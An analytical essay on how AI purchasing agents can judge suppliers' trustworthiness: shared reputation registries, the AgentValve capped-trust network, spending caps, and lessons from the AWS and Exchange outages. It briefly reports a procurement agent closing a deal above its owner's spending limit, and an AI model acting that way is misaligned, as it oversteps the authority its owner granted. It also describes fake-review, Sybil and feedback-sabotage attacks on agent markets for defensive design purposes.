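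Few companies would do all this work before buying $4,000 of parts. It's easier to ask a service that does it for everyone, and some already exist. Quicknode, which runs a website for browsing the registries, has its own reputation formula that counts only unrevoked ratings between 0 and 100. Xiong and colleagues describe another service, Helixa, which computes its own score for agents on Base instead of using the contract's average.

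If most agents come to use the same intermediary to read the ledger, it becomes the shared trust service that the ledger was supposed to replace, and it can fail in the same ways. If the intermediary went offline, the blockchain would keep running, but that would not help agents that never read the blockchain directly.

Supporters can reply that such a service would be easier to replace than a private one. A competitor on the ledger starts with the same review history as the market leader, whereas a company competing with a closed marketplace has to gather its own reviews. If the leader publishes its formula, outsiders can also check whether its scores follow from the records. Xiong and colleagues have already collected every identity and feedback event on three chains and recalculated agents' scores without the suspicious reviews. An outside researcher could rarely do the same with a private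 company's ratings. The threat of exposure and of losing customers gives a dominant service a reason to behave well.

The reply is weaker where a service adds private evidence, such as ASPERN's tests of which hosts answer. A competitor can run new tests but cannot repeat last month's. Competing services that draw on the same records may also share faults, since a convincing set of false reviews could mislead several of them at once.

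The contracts themselves are another shared point of failure. *ERC-8004 Upgradeable Implementation* describes versions of all three registries whose code an authorised party can replace. Chain.Love's copy, on the Filecoin blockchain, lists a single address as its owner, although a group may control such an address. A party with this power could change which feedback the registry accepts or how it computes an average. Outsiders could spot the change and rebuild the earlier records from the old transactions, which would remain on the chain. Meanwhile, every agent that queried the contract would get answers under the new rules. Allen and colleagues warn more generally that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only".

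Even with honest contracts and several good competitors, replacing a faulty service takes time, because somebody has to notice the error and each buyer's agent has to switch. Public records make both easier, but they don't recover the payments agents made in the meantime.

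## The case for personal trust and capped losses

ANS and ERC-8004 both leave the final decision to the buyer, but many buyers will probably just follow a popular score. The alternative is a system in which no transaction is decided by a global score. Each buyer sets the amount it is willing to lose to a given seller, and software enforces that limit even if the seller's reputation turns out to be false.

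The argument starts from Tomašev and colleagues' distinction between public reputation and each buyer's private trust. Suppose the parts supplier has a score of 92 out of 100. A large company whose servers are down tonight might reasonably pay it $4,000, while a small company that makes $4,000 a month in profit might reasonably refuse. Both have read the score correctly, but it doesn't measure how much a buyer can afford to lose.

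A score also puts no limit on the damage when it is wrong. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) warns that a buyer who turns a score directly into a payment may put any amount at risk. It cites evidence that one fake rating, costing about five cents or less, can lift a typical ERC-8004 agent's score over a threshold of 90. Private limits cap what each buyer loses to such an error, though the error still reaches everyone who relies on the score.

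Tomašev and colleagues would base an agent's limits on its reputation. Agents with low trust would face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while those with a strong reputation would work with little intervention. This is sensible if the ratings are sound, but swindlers who built their reputation on fake reviews would also escape the cap. A safer design needs a cap that fake reviews cannot raise.

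### Trust as a limited amount of money

AgentValve is a prototype of such a design. It adapts Bazaar, a 2011 system for online marketplaces, to a blockchain market with no central operator. It represents trust as a network of links between agents instead of as scores. Each link has a direction and a capacity in money. A link of $2,500 from the buyer to a wholesaler means the buyer trusts the wholesaler with up to $2,500. The wholesaler may trust the buyer with a different amount, or not at all.

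An agent can pay a stranger only if chains of links connect the two and the chains' combined capacity covers the payment. Suppose the purchasing agent has never dealt with the parts supplier, but has links to a wholesaler and a repair shop that have dealt with it.

| Path to the supplier | Buyer's link | Link to the supplier | Most the path can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the wholesaler | $2,500 | $3,000 | $2,500 |
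| Through the repair shop | $2,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

Each path can carry only as much as its smallest link allows, and the two paths together can carry just enough for the $4,000 order. A buyer with no chain of links to the supplier could not pay the supplier anything, however good the supplier's reviews were.

A program called a pathfinder looks for suitable paths outside the blockchain, where searching is cheaper. Anyone can run one, and the smart contract checks that every link in the proposed paths exists and has enough free capacity. If so, the contract sends the $4,000 to the supplier and, in the same step, reserves $2,500 on both links of the first path and $1,500 on both links of the second. The wholesaler and the repair shop never handle the money. No other payment can use the reserved capacity until the contract settles the reservation.

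The buyer's feedback then determines what happens to the reservation. Positive feedback releases it and creates a direct link of $4,000 from the buyer to the supplier. Neutral feedback releases it without adding trust. Negative feedback permanently destroys the reserved capacity, so the wholesaler's link to the supplier falls from $3,000 to $500 and the repair shop's falls to zero. This also protects other buyers who would have reached the supplier through them. But the buyer's own link to the wholesaler also falls to zero, although the wholesaler may have done nothing wrong and simply had a good experience with the supplier. If the buyer gives no feedback by a deadline, anyone can have the contract treat the silence as neutral.

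The first links come from trust roots, agents that the design assumes are honest. After that, trust grows mainly through payments that buyers rate positively.

### Why false identities don't raise the limit

In this analysis, every agent belongs to either an honest group or a dishonest group, and the trust roots are honest. *C* is the total capacity of all links from honest agents to dishonest ones. Network theorists call these links a cut, because removing them would leave no path from the honest group to the dishonest group.

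Suppose an honest buyer pays a dishonest seller an amount *W*. Every path the payment uses starts in the honest group and ends in the dishonest one, so it includes at least one crossing link. Since the paths together carry *W*, the payment reserves at least *W* of the crossing capacity. The contract never lets two payments reserve the same capacity at once. Let *F* be the value of all such payments still awaiting settlement, plus any more that the contract could admit at that moment. Then *F* ≤ *C*. This bound holds for any division that keeps the trust roots on the honest side, so nobody has to know which agents are dishonest.

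In Zhang and colleagues' example, two links with a capacity of 10 each run from honest agents into a group that a swindler controls, so the honest agents can have at most 20 at risk. The swindler can create any number of false identities and give the links among them a capacity of 1,000 each, but this doesn't create any new links from honest agents. Under a global score, by contrast, each false identity with good enough reviews could collect a full payment.

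The limit also applies to all honest buyers combined. If 10,000 agents trusted the same false score and each paid $4,000, they would put $40 million at risk. If the crossing links had a total capacity of $20,000, AgentValve would admit at most five of those orders at a time.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network built from Ethereum payments between owners of registered agents, and on an artificial one. They marked part of each network as dishonest, attached between one and 10,000 false identities to it, and compared AgentValve with two global rules, one based on the number of positive reviews and the other on the reported value of good transactions. With 10,000 identities, both global rules authorised 10,000 times as much as with one, while AgentValve's exposure did not change. The size of the gap is partly a result of the test's design, because the researchers made the amounts authorised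 by the global rules grow in proportion to the fake evidence, without a ceiling. The test mainly confirms that the software is consistent with the proof. The researchers held the links between the honest and dishonest parts of each network fixed, so the test does not show how easily a swindler could persuade honest agents to create more.

### How a patient swindler could still profit

A seller can raise its own limit by trading honestly first, because every positively rated payment adds its full value to the buyer's link to that seller. If a seller buys $100 of starting capacity and then delivers $6,000 of parts to satisfied customers, its incoming links total up to $6,100. It can then take that much in new orders and deliver nothing. If the honest sales at least covered their costs, the seller makes a large profit. AgentValve therefore limits this kind of fraud without making it unprofitable.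 Buyers could slow the growth of a seller's limit by leaving neutral feedback, but if they all did, honest sellers would not gain trust either.

AgentValve does not return stolen money. The contract pays the seller at once, so a cheated buyer's negative feedback protects only later payments. The bound also applies to only one moment and excludes losses buyers have already suffered. If buyers report every fraud in time, each theft uses up capacity and the swindler eventually runs out. But server parts can fail months after delivery, long after a feedback deadline. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the contract may then restore the capacity and let the same seller cheat again. A longer deadline would catch more fraud but tie up capacity for longer after honest sales. They suggest different deadlines for different services, which seems sensible, though they have not designed such a system.

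### Buyers who attack the network

Reservations allow a second attack, in which a dishonest buyer can send payments along honest agents' links and then give negative feedback whether or not anything went wrong. This destroys capacity that honest buyers need.

AgentValve makes the attacker pay for this. A payment from a dishonest buyer must cross an entry link, which runs from a dishonest agent to an honest one, before it can reach the links between honest agents. An entry link forms only when a dishonest buyer pays an honest seller and rates the payment positively, and its capacity equals the amount paid. Later negative feedback destroys capacity on the entry link too, so the attacker can use each dollar of it only once. The contract also limits every path to at most *H* links. At least one of these is an entry link, so at most *H* − 1 are between honest agents.

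If dishonest agents have paid honest ones a total of *P* through the system, their negative feedback can have destroyed at most (*H* − 1)*P* of the capacity between honest agents, where *H* is the maximum number of links. With a maximum of six links, an attacker who has paid honest agents $100 can destroy at most $500 of the capacity between them. New buyers can make a first payment through a trust root without an entry link, but they can't destroy more capacity than the amount they pay.

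On an artificial chain of equal links, the damage reached the bound exactly, rising from 1 to 15 times the attacker's spending as the maximum length rose from 2 to 16. On the Ethereum network, the average damage peaked at 3.6 times the attacker's spending, because honest links further along a path often had too little capacity to lose. A fuller count in the paper's discussion lowers the general bound to the larger of *H* − 2 and 1. If the attacker's last payment goes to an honest seller, it adds to *P*, and if it goes to an accomplice, one more link lies outside the honest group.

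The attacker's net cost may be far below *P* because it receives goods for its money, and a refund can return the money without removing the capacity the purchase created. Zhang and colleagues also describe a less noticeable version of the attack, in which a buyer repeatedly reserves links and lets each reservation run until the deadline, so that honest buyers can't use them.

Some links also matter much more than their capacity suggests. When the researchers gave every link in the Ethereum network equal capacity, removing the most central one disconnected 12% of the connected pairs of agents. Removing the five most central links disconnected 30%, compared with less than 1% for five random links. An attacker can find these central links because the whole network is public. The artificial networks held up much better: removing 1% of their links disconnected at most about 2% of connected pairs.

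### Newcomers, refused payments and fees

A new seller has no incoming links, so nobody can pay it. AgentValve lets it pay a non-refundable fee of *W* to add *W* of capacity from a trust root, as long as the root's budget allows. A supplier taking a $4,000 order through this link alone would have to pay $4,000 first. Zhang and colleagues expect newcomers to pay a modest fee, make small sales and build trust from there. This favours established sellers and is hard on honest newcomers whose products are expensive.

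Free entry causes problems too, as the flood of empty registrations under ERC-8004 shows. If starting capacity were free, a swindler could collect it again with every new identity. Because the fee equals the capacity, a swindler who pays $1,000 to enter can steal at most $1,000 with the capacity that fee buys, and gains nothing by splitting the fee among many identities.

Refused payments are a bigger problem at present. The Ethereum network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, and less than 2% of ordered pairs of owners had any path between them. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 test payments between connected pairs, none larger than the median link, which was worth about $12. The network could not carry 44% of these payments by any route. The system admitted 50% when it could use up to eight paths per payment and up to ten links per path, but only 13% when limited to a single path and two links.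 Only about one link in a hundred was large enough for a $4,000 order. These results probably overstate what the network could carry, since the researchers counted every past payment as if the buyer had rated it positively.

They expect a larger market to have denser links. On an artificial network of 8,192 agents, each with six outgoing links, the system admitted 99% of payments when it allowed two paths of up to eight links. But those links were spread far more evenly than in the real data, and popular sellers cause congestion even on an artificial network. When 1,600 requests arrived at once on a network of 2,048 agents and crowded onto the same links, the system admitted only 37% of them, although clients looked for a new path after a refusal. In the Ethereum data, 87% of payments went to somebody the payer had paid before, and a direct link from the earlier purchase could carry many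 of these. Such links help less with payments to strangers, which are the reason agents need a trust service.

After a refusal, the buyer can still place a smaller order and order the rest once those parts arrive, or ask a person to approve a payment outside the system. A company that can't afford to lose $4,000 may reasonably accept some refused orders, but when a company's servers are down, refusals may cost it more than the fraud they prevent.

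The contract's checks also cost money. Admitting a payment over a single direct link cost about $0.04 to $0.21 at the Ethereum prices in the paper, roughly three times the cost of an ordinary token transfer. A single path of eight links would cost about $0.11 to $0.56. These fees hardly matter for a $4,000 order, but the x402 payments that Jin and colleagues counted averaged about five and a half cents, and the check could cost more than the goods for purchases that small.

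### Trust roots and the blockchain

The trust roots are a kind of shared trust service. Whoever sets up AgentValve chooses them, and every newcomer may depend on them. The proof assumes that the roots are honest. This assumption matters most for new buyers, whose first payment can pass through a root they have no existing link to. A dishonest root could build large links to accomplices and expose new buyers to losses outside the bound.

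Still, a root has less discretion than a rating agency. It sets a budget in advance, and the contract automatically grants capacity to sellers who pay the fee, so the root issues no verdicts on individual sellers that someone could buy. A deployment can use several roots, and buyers need them less as they build their own links.

The blockchain is harder to avoid because it is part of the shared system that stores and enforces each buyer's personal trust. Zhang and colleagues assume that it is secure and treat it as a black box. If it stopped, AgentValve couldn't admit any payments, and a bug in the contract could undo the limits for everyone. Zhang and colleagues also suggest using a stablecoin, a token meant to hold a steady price, which would add dependence on its issuer. The pathfinders pose less risk because the contract rejects invalid routes, but a client that relies on one pathfinder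 can't pay by this method while it is down.

### Caps, consent and reversal

Buyers can have much of this protection without a trust network. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends limiting the action itself with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result. Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, writes from the perspective of a service that receives a request from a customer's agent.

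The service makes three checks on every consequential request. First, it checks the digital signature of the company that runs the agent. Second, it checks that the customer's permission covers this exact action and is still valid. Third, it applies its own caps and asks the customer to confirm anything unusual or irreversible. If all three checks pass, the service acts and sends the customer a receipt, so that they can challenge what the agent did. In the Australian report's case, a procurement agent closed a deal above its owner's new spending limit. The second check would have helped if the seller had been able to see the new limit.

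Loosemore argues that no single badge can make an agent trustworthy, and that limits on the action still protect the service when an agent shows no evidence. The second point has become more important since the briefing appeared in August. *APIs so good, AI Agents prefer them* (Loosemore, 2026), published in October, calls the briefing's process "idealised" because some agents now try to pass as human and services are in an arms race to detect them. A service can't check the signature of an agent it takes for a person, but it can still limit the size of any order.

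Caps are already in use. *My first agentic purchase. Rubicon crossed* (Loosemore, 2026) describes how Loosemore let an agent find and buy a replacement saw blade with a temporary virtual card backed by only £20. Loosemore could not have lost more than £20 on the card, even if the seller, the agent and every rating had been false. In October, *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Walmart would soon let customers set limits such as $50 or $100 for their agents, which would never see the customer's card number.

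A cap on each purchase is not enough, because an agent that makes a hundred $50 purchases has spent $5,000. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, an article by the law firm Ashfords, lists other limits that a customer's consent should translate into, including approved payees, how often the agent may pay and for how long. Personal caps also don't limit the total loss across buyers. If 10,000 people with £20 cards buy from the same false shop, they can lose £200,000 together, whereas AgentValve's bound covers all buyers jointly. A cap also does little for a large single order, because a cap high enough to buy $4,000 of parts allows a $4,000 loss.

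Large purchases therefore depend more on getting a person's consent and being able to reverse the purchase. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls for irreversible actions, such as financial trades. For high-stakes tasks, they would grant permission only when the agent needs it and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. But they note that human checks can become a bottleneck. Someone who has to confirm every order may start approving them without reading. And if they see only the agent's summary and the supplier's good score, they are relying on the same false information as the agent.

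They also propose automatic circuit breakers, which would cancel an agent's permissions if its reputation score suddenly dropped. This would stop a hijacked agent quickly. But if many systems used the same score, one false drop could halt an honest agent's work on all of them at once. The circuit breakers would then bring back the dependence that personal limits were meant to remove.

Reversing a payment can help after every check has failed, but somebody has to pay for it. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that British rules on payment fraud could be a model for agents. When a fraudster tricks a consumer into sending money, the consumer's payment company must usually reimburse the consumer, up to £85,000, and the company that received the money bears half the cost. This gives the receiving company a reason to check its own customers more carefully, which a buyer's agent cannot do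 from outside. However, the cap limits the size of each claim but not the number that arrive at once.

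## Whether agents can cope when a service fails for everyone at once

Claims are most likely to arrive all at once after a fault in a service that thousands of agents use. Two recent cloud outages show what happens when a service that many programs depend on stops responding.

### How Amazon lost its database's address

On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, lost the internet address of its database DynamoDB. Many customers in its northern Virginia region use DynamoDB, as do many other AWS services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that automated software keeps DynamoDB's DNS records up to date. A program called the Planner regularly writes plans listing which servers should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run independently in separate zones and copy new plans into DNS,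 so that updates continue if one copy fails.

That night two of the copies interfered with each other. Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition because the result depends on which program finishes first.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then met unusually long delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the newest one.
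3. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor wrote its old plan over the new one. Its earlier check was out of date by then and didn't prevent this.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in use, and every address in DynamoDB's regional record disappeared with it.

New connections to DynamoDB failed because its DNS record was empty, although its servers were still working. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. Running three copies of the Enactor in separate zones protects against a power cut in one zone, but it didn't protect against a flaw in the code they shared. This flaw could only cause a failure when at least two copies were running.

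Engineers traced the problem to DNS within an hour and restored the record at 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after it disappeared. Clients reconnected over the next 15 minutes, as their stored copies of the bad record expired. But some of the systems that depended on DynamoDB did not recover with it. The software that manages the physical servers behind AWS's virtual computers needs DynamoDB to renew a lease with each server every few minutes, so the leases ran out during the outage. When the database returned, the software tried to renew so many leases that they timed out before it could finish, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers began to limit incoming work and restart machines at 4:14 a.m., and the software had renewed all the leases by 5:28. A backlog of network settings then held up new virtual computers until mid-morning,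 and the last of the main disruptions ended at 2:20 p.m., nearly 12 hours after engineers restored the record.

Some customers coped much better than others. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their tables in other regions could use them, although the copies fell out of sync with Virginia. Services that check identity were disrupted. Many people could not sign in to AWS's management console until 1:25 a.m., and the service that issues temporary login credentials had errors at night and again in the morning.

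Outages of this size are rare. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant, Roman Siewko, who put availability at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95% over five years. That is about 14 hours of downtime in one year and 22 hours in five, so most of the five-year total came in the final year. A company can learn little from a 99.95% average about whether it can survive 14 hours of downtime in a row.

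### How waiting clients kept Exchange down

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed for most of a day on 12 and 13 November 2026. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect on the gateway servers that connect mail programs to Exchange. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft had installed the faulty code in July. Its tests missed the problem because they ran on machines with fewer processor cores.

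Three fairly ordinary conditions then coincided. Planned maintenance had taken nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service, traffic from the chat service Teams had moved to the same gateway, and North American demand reached its daily peak. Servers began to lock up. Microsoft's software automatically moved their traffic to the remaining working servers, which locked up too, until more than 80% had stopped responding.

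Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) tracks the collapse from outside, using traffic data from many broadband providers. Fourteen minutes after it began at 17:35 UTC, half of the 32 worst-hit locations had less than half their normal traffic. After an hour, total Exchange traffic was down 84%. Responses from Microsoft settled at about 73% below normal, while connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above their expected level because mail programs and phones kept retrying. At the peak, there were about six times as many attempts per response as usual.

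These attempts made the repair much harder. As servers came back, waiting traffic overwhelmed them and they stopped responding again. At 7:20 the next morning engineers began installing the earlier, working code, and they brought servers back in batches. Traffic began to recover at about 11:20, nearly 18 hours after the collapse. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* reports that by 18:10 traffic was about 6% above normal. Microsoft counts a longer disruption, which 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* gives as 16:20 UTC on the first day to 16:10 on the second, or 23 hours and 50 minutes.

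Infoblox calls the outage a metastable failure. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) for a pattern they had seen during years of running large systems. In such a failure, a temporary event, such as a burst of demand, overloads a busy system. The overload then creates extra work, which keeps the system overloaded after that event ends.

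Exchange only partly fits the definition, because the defect stayed in place until engineers removed it the next morning. Still, most servers had not recovered by then, even though the American peak had passed many hours earlier and connection attempts had eased overnight. The AWS lease software fits better, because it stayed stuck until engineers cut its workload, nearly two hours after the DNS record was corrected at 2:25 a.m.

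*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) shows how retries can keep a server overloaded after a burst of demand ends. In the paper's simulation, a server can handle 10 requests per second and receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within nine seconds tries again, up to three times. Demand jumps to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds, then returns to 9.5. Without retries, a queue of 100 requests would drain in about 200 seconds, because the server can handle half a request per second more than it receives. With retries, the queue was still full 600 seconds after the burst ended.

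This happens because clients give up after nine seconds and send a new request. A request that joins the queue behind 90 others waits about that long, so the server ends up working on requests that nobody is waiting for, while the retries keep the queue long. When the researchers cut new requests to 8 per second, the queue drained quickly. Recovery therefore required turning away customers the server could normally have handled.

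*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) draws on hundreds of incident reports and identifies 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and operators had to shed load to recover from more than half. The sample leans towards severe outages because companies seldom publish reports on small ones.

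### What retries by agents would add

A purchasing agent may reach a rating service through several layers of software. For example, its tool might call a company gateway, which calls a registry, which calls the rating service. If the rating service fails and each of the three callers tries twice, it receives eight requests for a single check. This follows a calculation by Uber, whose engineers work on the same problem in their own systems. The examples in Cloudflare's documentation for its agent software allow up to five attempts. If all three callers made five attempts, a single check could become 125 requests.

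The language model can add to the load by calling a tool again after a timeout, even though the underlying software has already retried. It may also give up on that supplier and look for five others, each of which needs its own check. In the Exchange outage, attempts eased overnight, probably because fewer people were using their devices. There would be no such lull with agents that work through the night. Nobody has yet had to restart a rating service with thousands of agents waiting for it, so all this is inference, but each step is ordinary behaviour for current software.

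Limiting, delaying or deprioritizing retries can help. Uber calculates that if retries can add at most 10% to the requests at each step, the load on the failing service rises by a third instead of eightfold. If only the last caller in the chain can retry, the load rises by 10%. In a model from *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the failure disappeared when clients used exponential backoff, waiting longer after each failed attempt. It also disappeared when the server handled original requests before retries, which avoided the extra delay from backoff.

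AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* recommends similar measures for AI agents. Each agent should wait a random time before retrying, so that they don't all retry at once, and should retry only a limited number of times. A shared counter should also track retries across all of a company's agents and block further ones once the total is too high. AWS suggests DynamoDB as one place to keep this counter. A company that kept it there in northern Virginia would have lost its protection against retry storms at the start of the October outage, so agents also need a limit that works without the counter.

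A company can impose these retry rules on its own agents but not on agents run by others. An agent that retries every second may get an answer before agents that wait longer, but its extra requests add to the load that affects every client. A shared trust service must therefore be able to refuse excess requests with little computation and let clients back in gradually after an outage.

A single repeated payment can do more harm than a single repeated lookup. If a payment request times out, the agent can't tell whether the money moved. The usual safeguard is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every attempt so that the payment service can recognise a repeat. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether language models reuse the right key in simulated software tasks. When the prompt offered a second key, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right one in 10 of 40 cases if the second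 was described as "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 if it was described as "Alternative key string". Two related models, Sol and Terra, reused the right key every time. Stronger models may avoid the mistake, but it seems safer to have ordinary code attach the key than to let the model choose it.

### When the service answers wrongly for everyone

An agent can notice an outage, but it may not notice when a working service gives wrong answers. On 31 January 2009, Google's search engine kept working but labelled every result "This site may harm your computer". Google said the fault occurred between 6:30 and 7:25 a.m. Pacific time and was caused by "human error", in a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *Google Broke Because of Human Error* (2009). An update to the list of dangerous sites contained a bare "/", which Google's software treated as a match for every web address. The Next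 Web says the update came from StopBadware, a nonprofit, but Miller (2009), in *Google Sees Malware Everywhere*, quotes Google as saying that it maintained the list itself.

*This site may harm your computer* (Slee, 2009) describes the morning from a user's side. The BBC and Wikipedia both carried the warning, and Slee could not reach any site from the search results. The page meant to explain each warning returned a server error, so the obvious way to check the warnings had also failed.

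Slee could see at once that something was wrong with Google, because nobody believes that the whole web is dangerous. A purchasing agent that checks one supplier would see only one ordinary warning. It would reject its supplier, and the other 9,999 agents would each reject theirs. A rule for what to do when the service doesn't answer wouldn't help, because every agent would have received an answer.

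AWS had the same problem in October 2025. Its customer support site was designed to bypass the subsystem that holds account information if it failed to respond properly. During the outage, the subsystem returned invalid data instead of failing to respond, so the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

Mail servers have a simple test for this kind of fault. They consult blocklists of addresses that send spam, and some abandoned lists have ended up listing every address on the internet. Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, say that a working blocklist must never list 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. If a list contains it, the mail server should treat the list as broken. An agent that relies on a trust service could run a similar test by regularly asking about one provider the agent knows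 to be good and an invented one that the service has agreed to mark as bad. The first query would have exposed Google's error immediately. Neither query would catch a false verdict on a single provider, and someone running a forged service could learn to answer both correctly.

Blocklist operators sometimes list every address on purpose. In CircleID's *When DNSBLs Go Bad* (2015), one operator describes mail servers that kept querying wrong versions of its blocklist's name. The operator tried very long delays, then sent the queries to name servers that didn't exist, hoping somebody would investigate the slow mail, but nobody did. Finally, the operator answered every query as if the address were on the list, despite knowing that the published guidelines advise against it. Those mail servers had been running without a working check, and their owners hadn't noticed. A company whose agents fail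 open could easily end up in the same position unless the agents report each missing answer to a person.

Even a list that blocks everyone may go unnoticed. Word to the Wise (2018) explains that most mail filters add up evidence from many sources and usually give a badly run list very little weight. This protects mail from one bad list, but it also lets that list stay in use for years.

Missing data can be as dangerous as a false entry. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a clean-up job at Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything, and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses before engineers stopped it. If a trust service's list of bad suppliers becomes empty, every supplier passes, whereas if its list of approved suppliers becomes empty, every supplier fails. An agent should therefore treat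 either list suddenly becoming empty as a fault.

### Whether to proceed without an answer

When a trust service gives no usable answer, an agent has to either proceed without the check (fail open) or stop (fail closed). The better choice depends on what is at stake. Suppose 2% of providers are bad, a bad one costs the buyer $500, and a good deal is worth $5. Buying without a check has an expected loss of $10 (2% of $500) and an expected gain of $4.90 (98% of $5), so the agent should stop.

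A cap on each transaction can reverse this. If the buyer can lose no more than $50, the expected loss falls to $1 and the agent should proceed. But suppose an attacker caused the outage to sell during it, and 20% of the providers agents now meet are bad. Then the expected loss is $10 even with the cap, the expected gain is $4, and the agent should stop again.

| Situation | Bad providers | Loss to a bad one | Expected loss | Expected gain | Better choice |
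|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental outage, no cap | 2% | $500 | $10 | $4.90 | Stop |
| Accidental outage, $50 cap | 2% | $50 | $1 | $4.90 | Proceed |
| Deliberate outage, $50 cap | 20% | $50 | $10 | $4 | Stop |

If a share *q* of providers is bad, a bad one costs *L* and a good deal is worth *G*, an agent gains on average by proceeding when *qL* < (1 − *q*)*G*, or *q* < *G*/(*G* + *L*). The limit is about 1% bad providers without the cap and about 9% with it. If 20% are bad, the cap would have to be below $20 for the agent to gain by proceeding.

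The agent usually can't tell whether an outage is an accident. With the $50 cap, proceeding gains $3.90 on average in an accidental outage and loses $6 in a deliberate one, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the outage is deliberate is below about 39%. That chance depends partly on what agents do. If 10,000 agents are known to proceed during outages and a fifth of them meet swindlers, the swindlers can collect 2,000 payments of $50, or $100,000, and somebody may well be willing to cause an outage for that much. A company can reduce the temptation by letting its agents make only a few small purchases per outage.

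The cap also has to reduce the loss by a larger proportion than it reduces the gain. If the buyer stays within a $50 limit by ordering a tenth of the goods, the good deal is worth only 50 cents, and the expected loss of $1 is again too high. A $50 deposit, with the rest due on delivery, would still allow the full $5 gain.

These calculations leave out the harm done by waiting. There is almost none if the supplier will still have the goods tomorrow, but a company whose servers are down may be right to proceed even without a cap. During the Exchange outage, Microsoft allowed more time to deliver incoming email, so senders didn't get their messages back as undeliverable and most of the harm was delay. A purchasing agent could hold its less urgent orders in the same way.

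### What browsers did when the check failed

Web browsers faced this choice for years with certificate revocation. While connecting to a site, many used to ask the certificate authority's server whether the authority had revoked the site's certificate. If the server didn't answer, most browsers loaded the page anyway, because if they had failed closed, a fault at one large authority would have cut people off from every site that used its certificates.

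This was a reasonable way to handle accidental failures, but it gave almost no protection against attackers. To use a stolen certificate, a thief generally has to control part of the victim's connection, for instance through a café's wireless network. A thief in that position can also block the query to the authority, so the check fails when it is needed. In 2012 Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, compared it to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. That year Google removed most of these online checks from its Chrome browser and instead sent browsers a list of important revoked certificates in advance.

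If the browser receives the list in advance, it doesn't need an answer when it connects. But a list small enough to send to everyone leaves out many revocations, and it is only as recent as its last update. Alternatively, the website can fetch a recent signed statement from the authority and present it with the certificate. ANS's short-lived status tokens work in much the same way. An agent can safely refuse a supplier that has no recent statement, as long as suppliers can renew their statements well before the old ones expire. A short outage at the authority then doesn't cause agents to refuse suppliers.

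### How long to rely on an old answer

Each of these solutions replaces a live query with a stored answer, and somebody has to decide how long that answer remains good. If agents kept every answer for 24 hours, an answer fetched just before the service failed would have outlasted both the AWS outage and the Exchange outage, though the latter by only ten minutes. But if the service revoked a supplier just after an agent's lookup, the agent would keep trusting that supplier for a day.

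Most answers would not be so fresh. If agents fetch a new answer only when the old one expires, the ages of their answers are spread fairly evenly between zero and 24 hours when an outage starts. About 39% would still be valid at the end of an outage as long as AWS's, and less than 1% at the end of one as long as Exchange's.

An agent can do better by refreshing its saved answers every hour while the service works, and using answers up to 24 hours old only when the service fails.

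| Policy | Longest trust in a revoked supplier, normally | The same, during an outage | Answers valid after 14.5 hours (AWS) | Answers valid after 23 hours 50 minutes (Exchange) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep for 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | None | None |
| Keep for 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 39% | Under 1% |
| Refresh hourly, keep for up to 24 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | All | 17% |

Raising the limit in the last row to 25 hours would have kept every answer valid through the Exchange outage too. ANS's offline limit of 2 hours and 10 minutes would have run out before AWS restored its DNS record. The limit should probably depend on the purchase, with a day for small, capped orders and an hour or less for a $4,000 payment.

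Hourly refreshing adds load to the service. If 10,000 agents each follow 50 suppliers, the service receives about 139 lookups per second instead of about 6. Stored answers can also hide how much the service depends on them. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests per second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets the system serve 3,000, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. If agents' stored answers all expired during a long outage, their lookups would cause a similar surge when the service came back. Agents should therefore refresh at random times and start with the suppliers they need that day.

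Agents should also store bad answers for less time than good ones. In Google's case, caching bad answers for 24 hours would have left agents without suppliers for a day because of a 55-minute mistake. If the new answer is empty or an error, the agent can keep the previous one until it expires. The agent should act at once on an explicit, signed revocation, unless the test queries show that the service has started revoking everyone.

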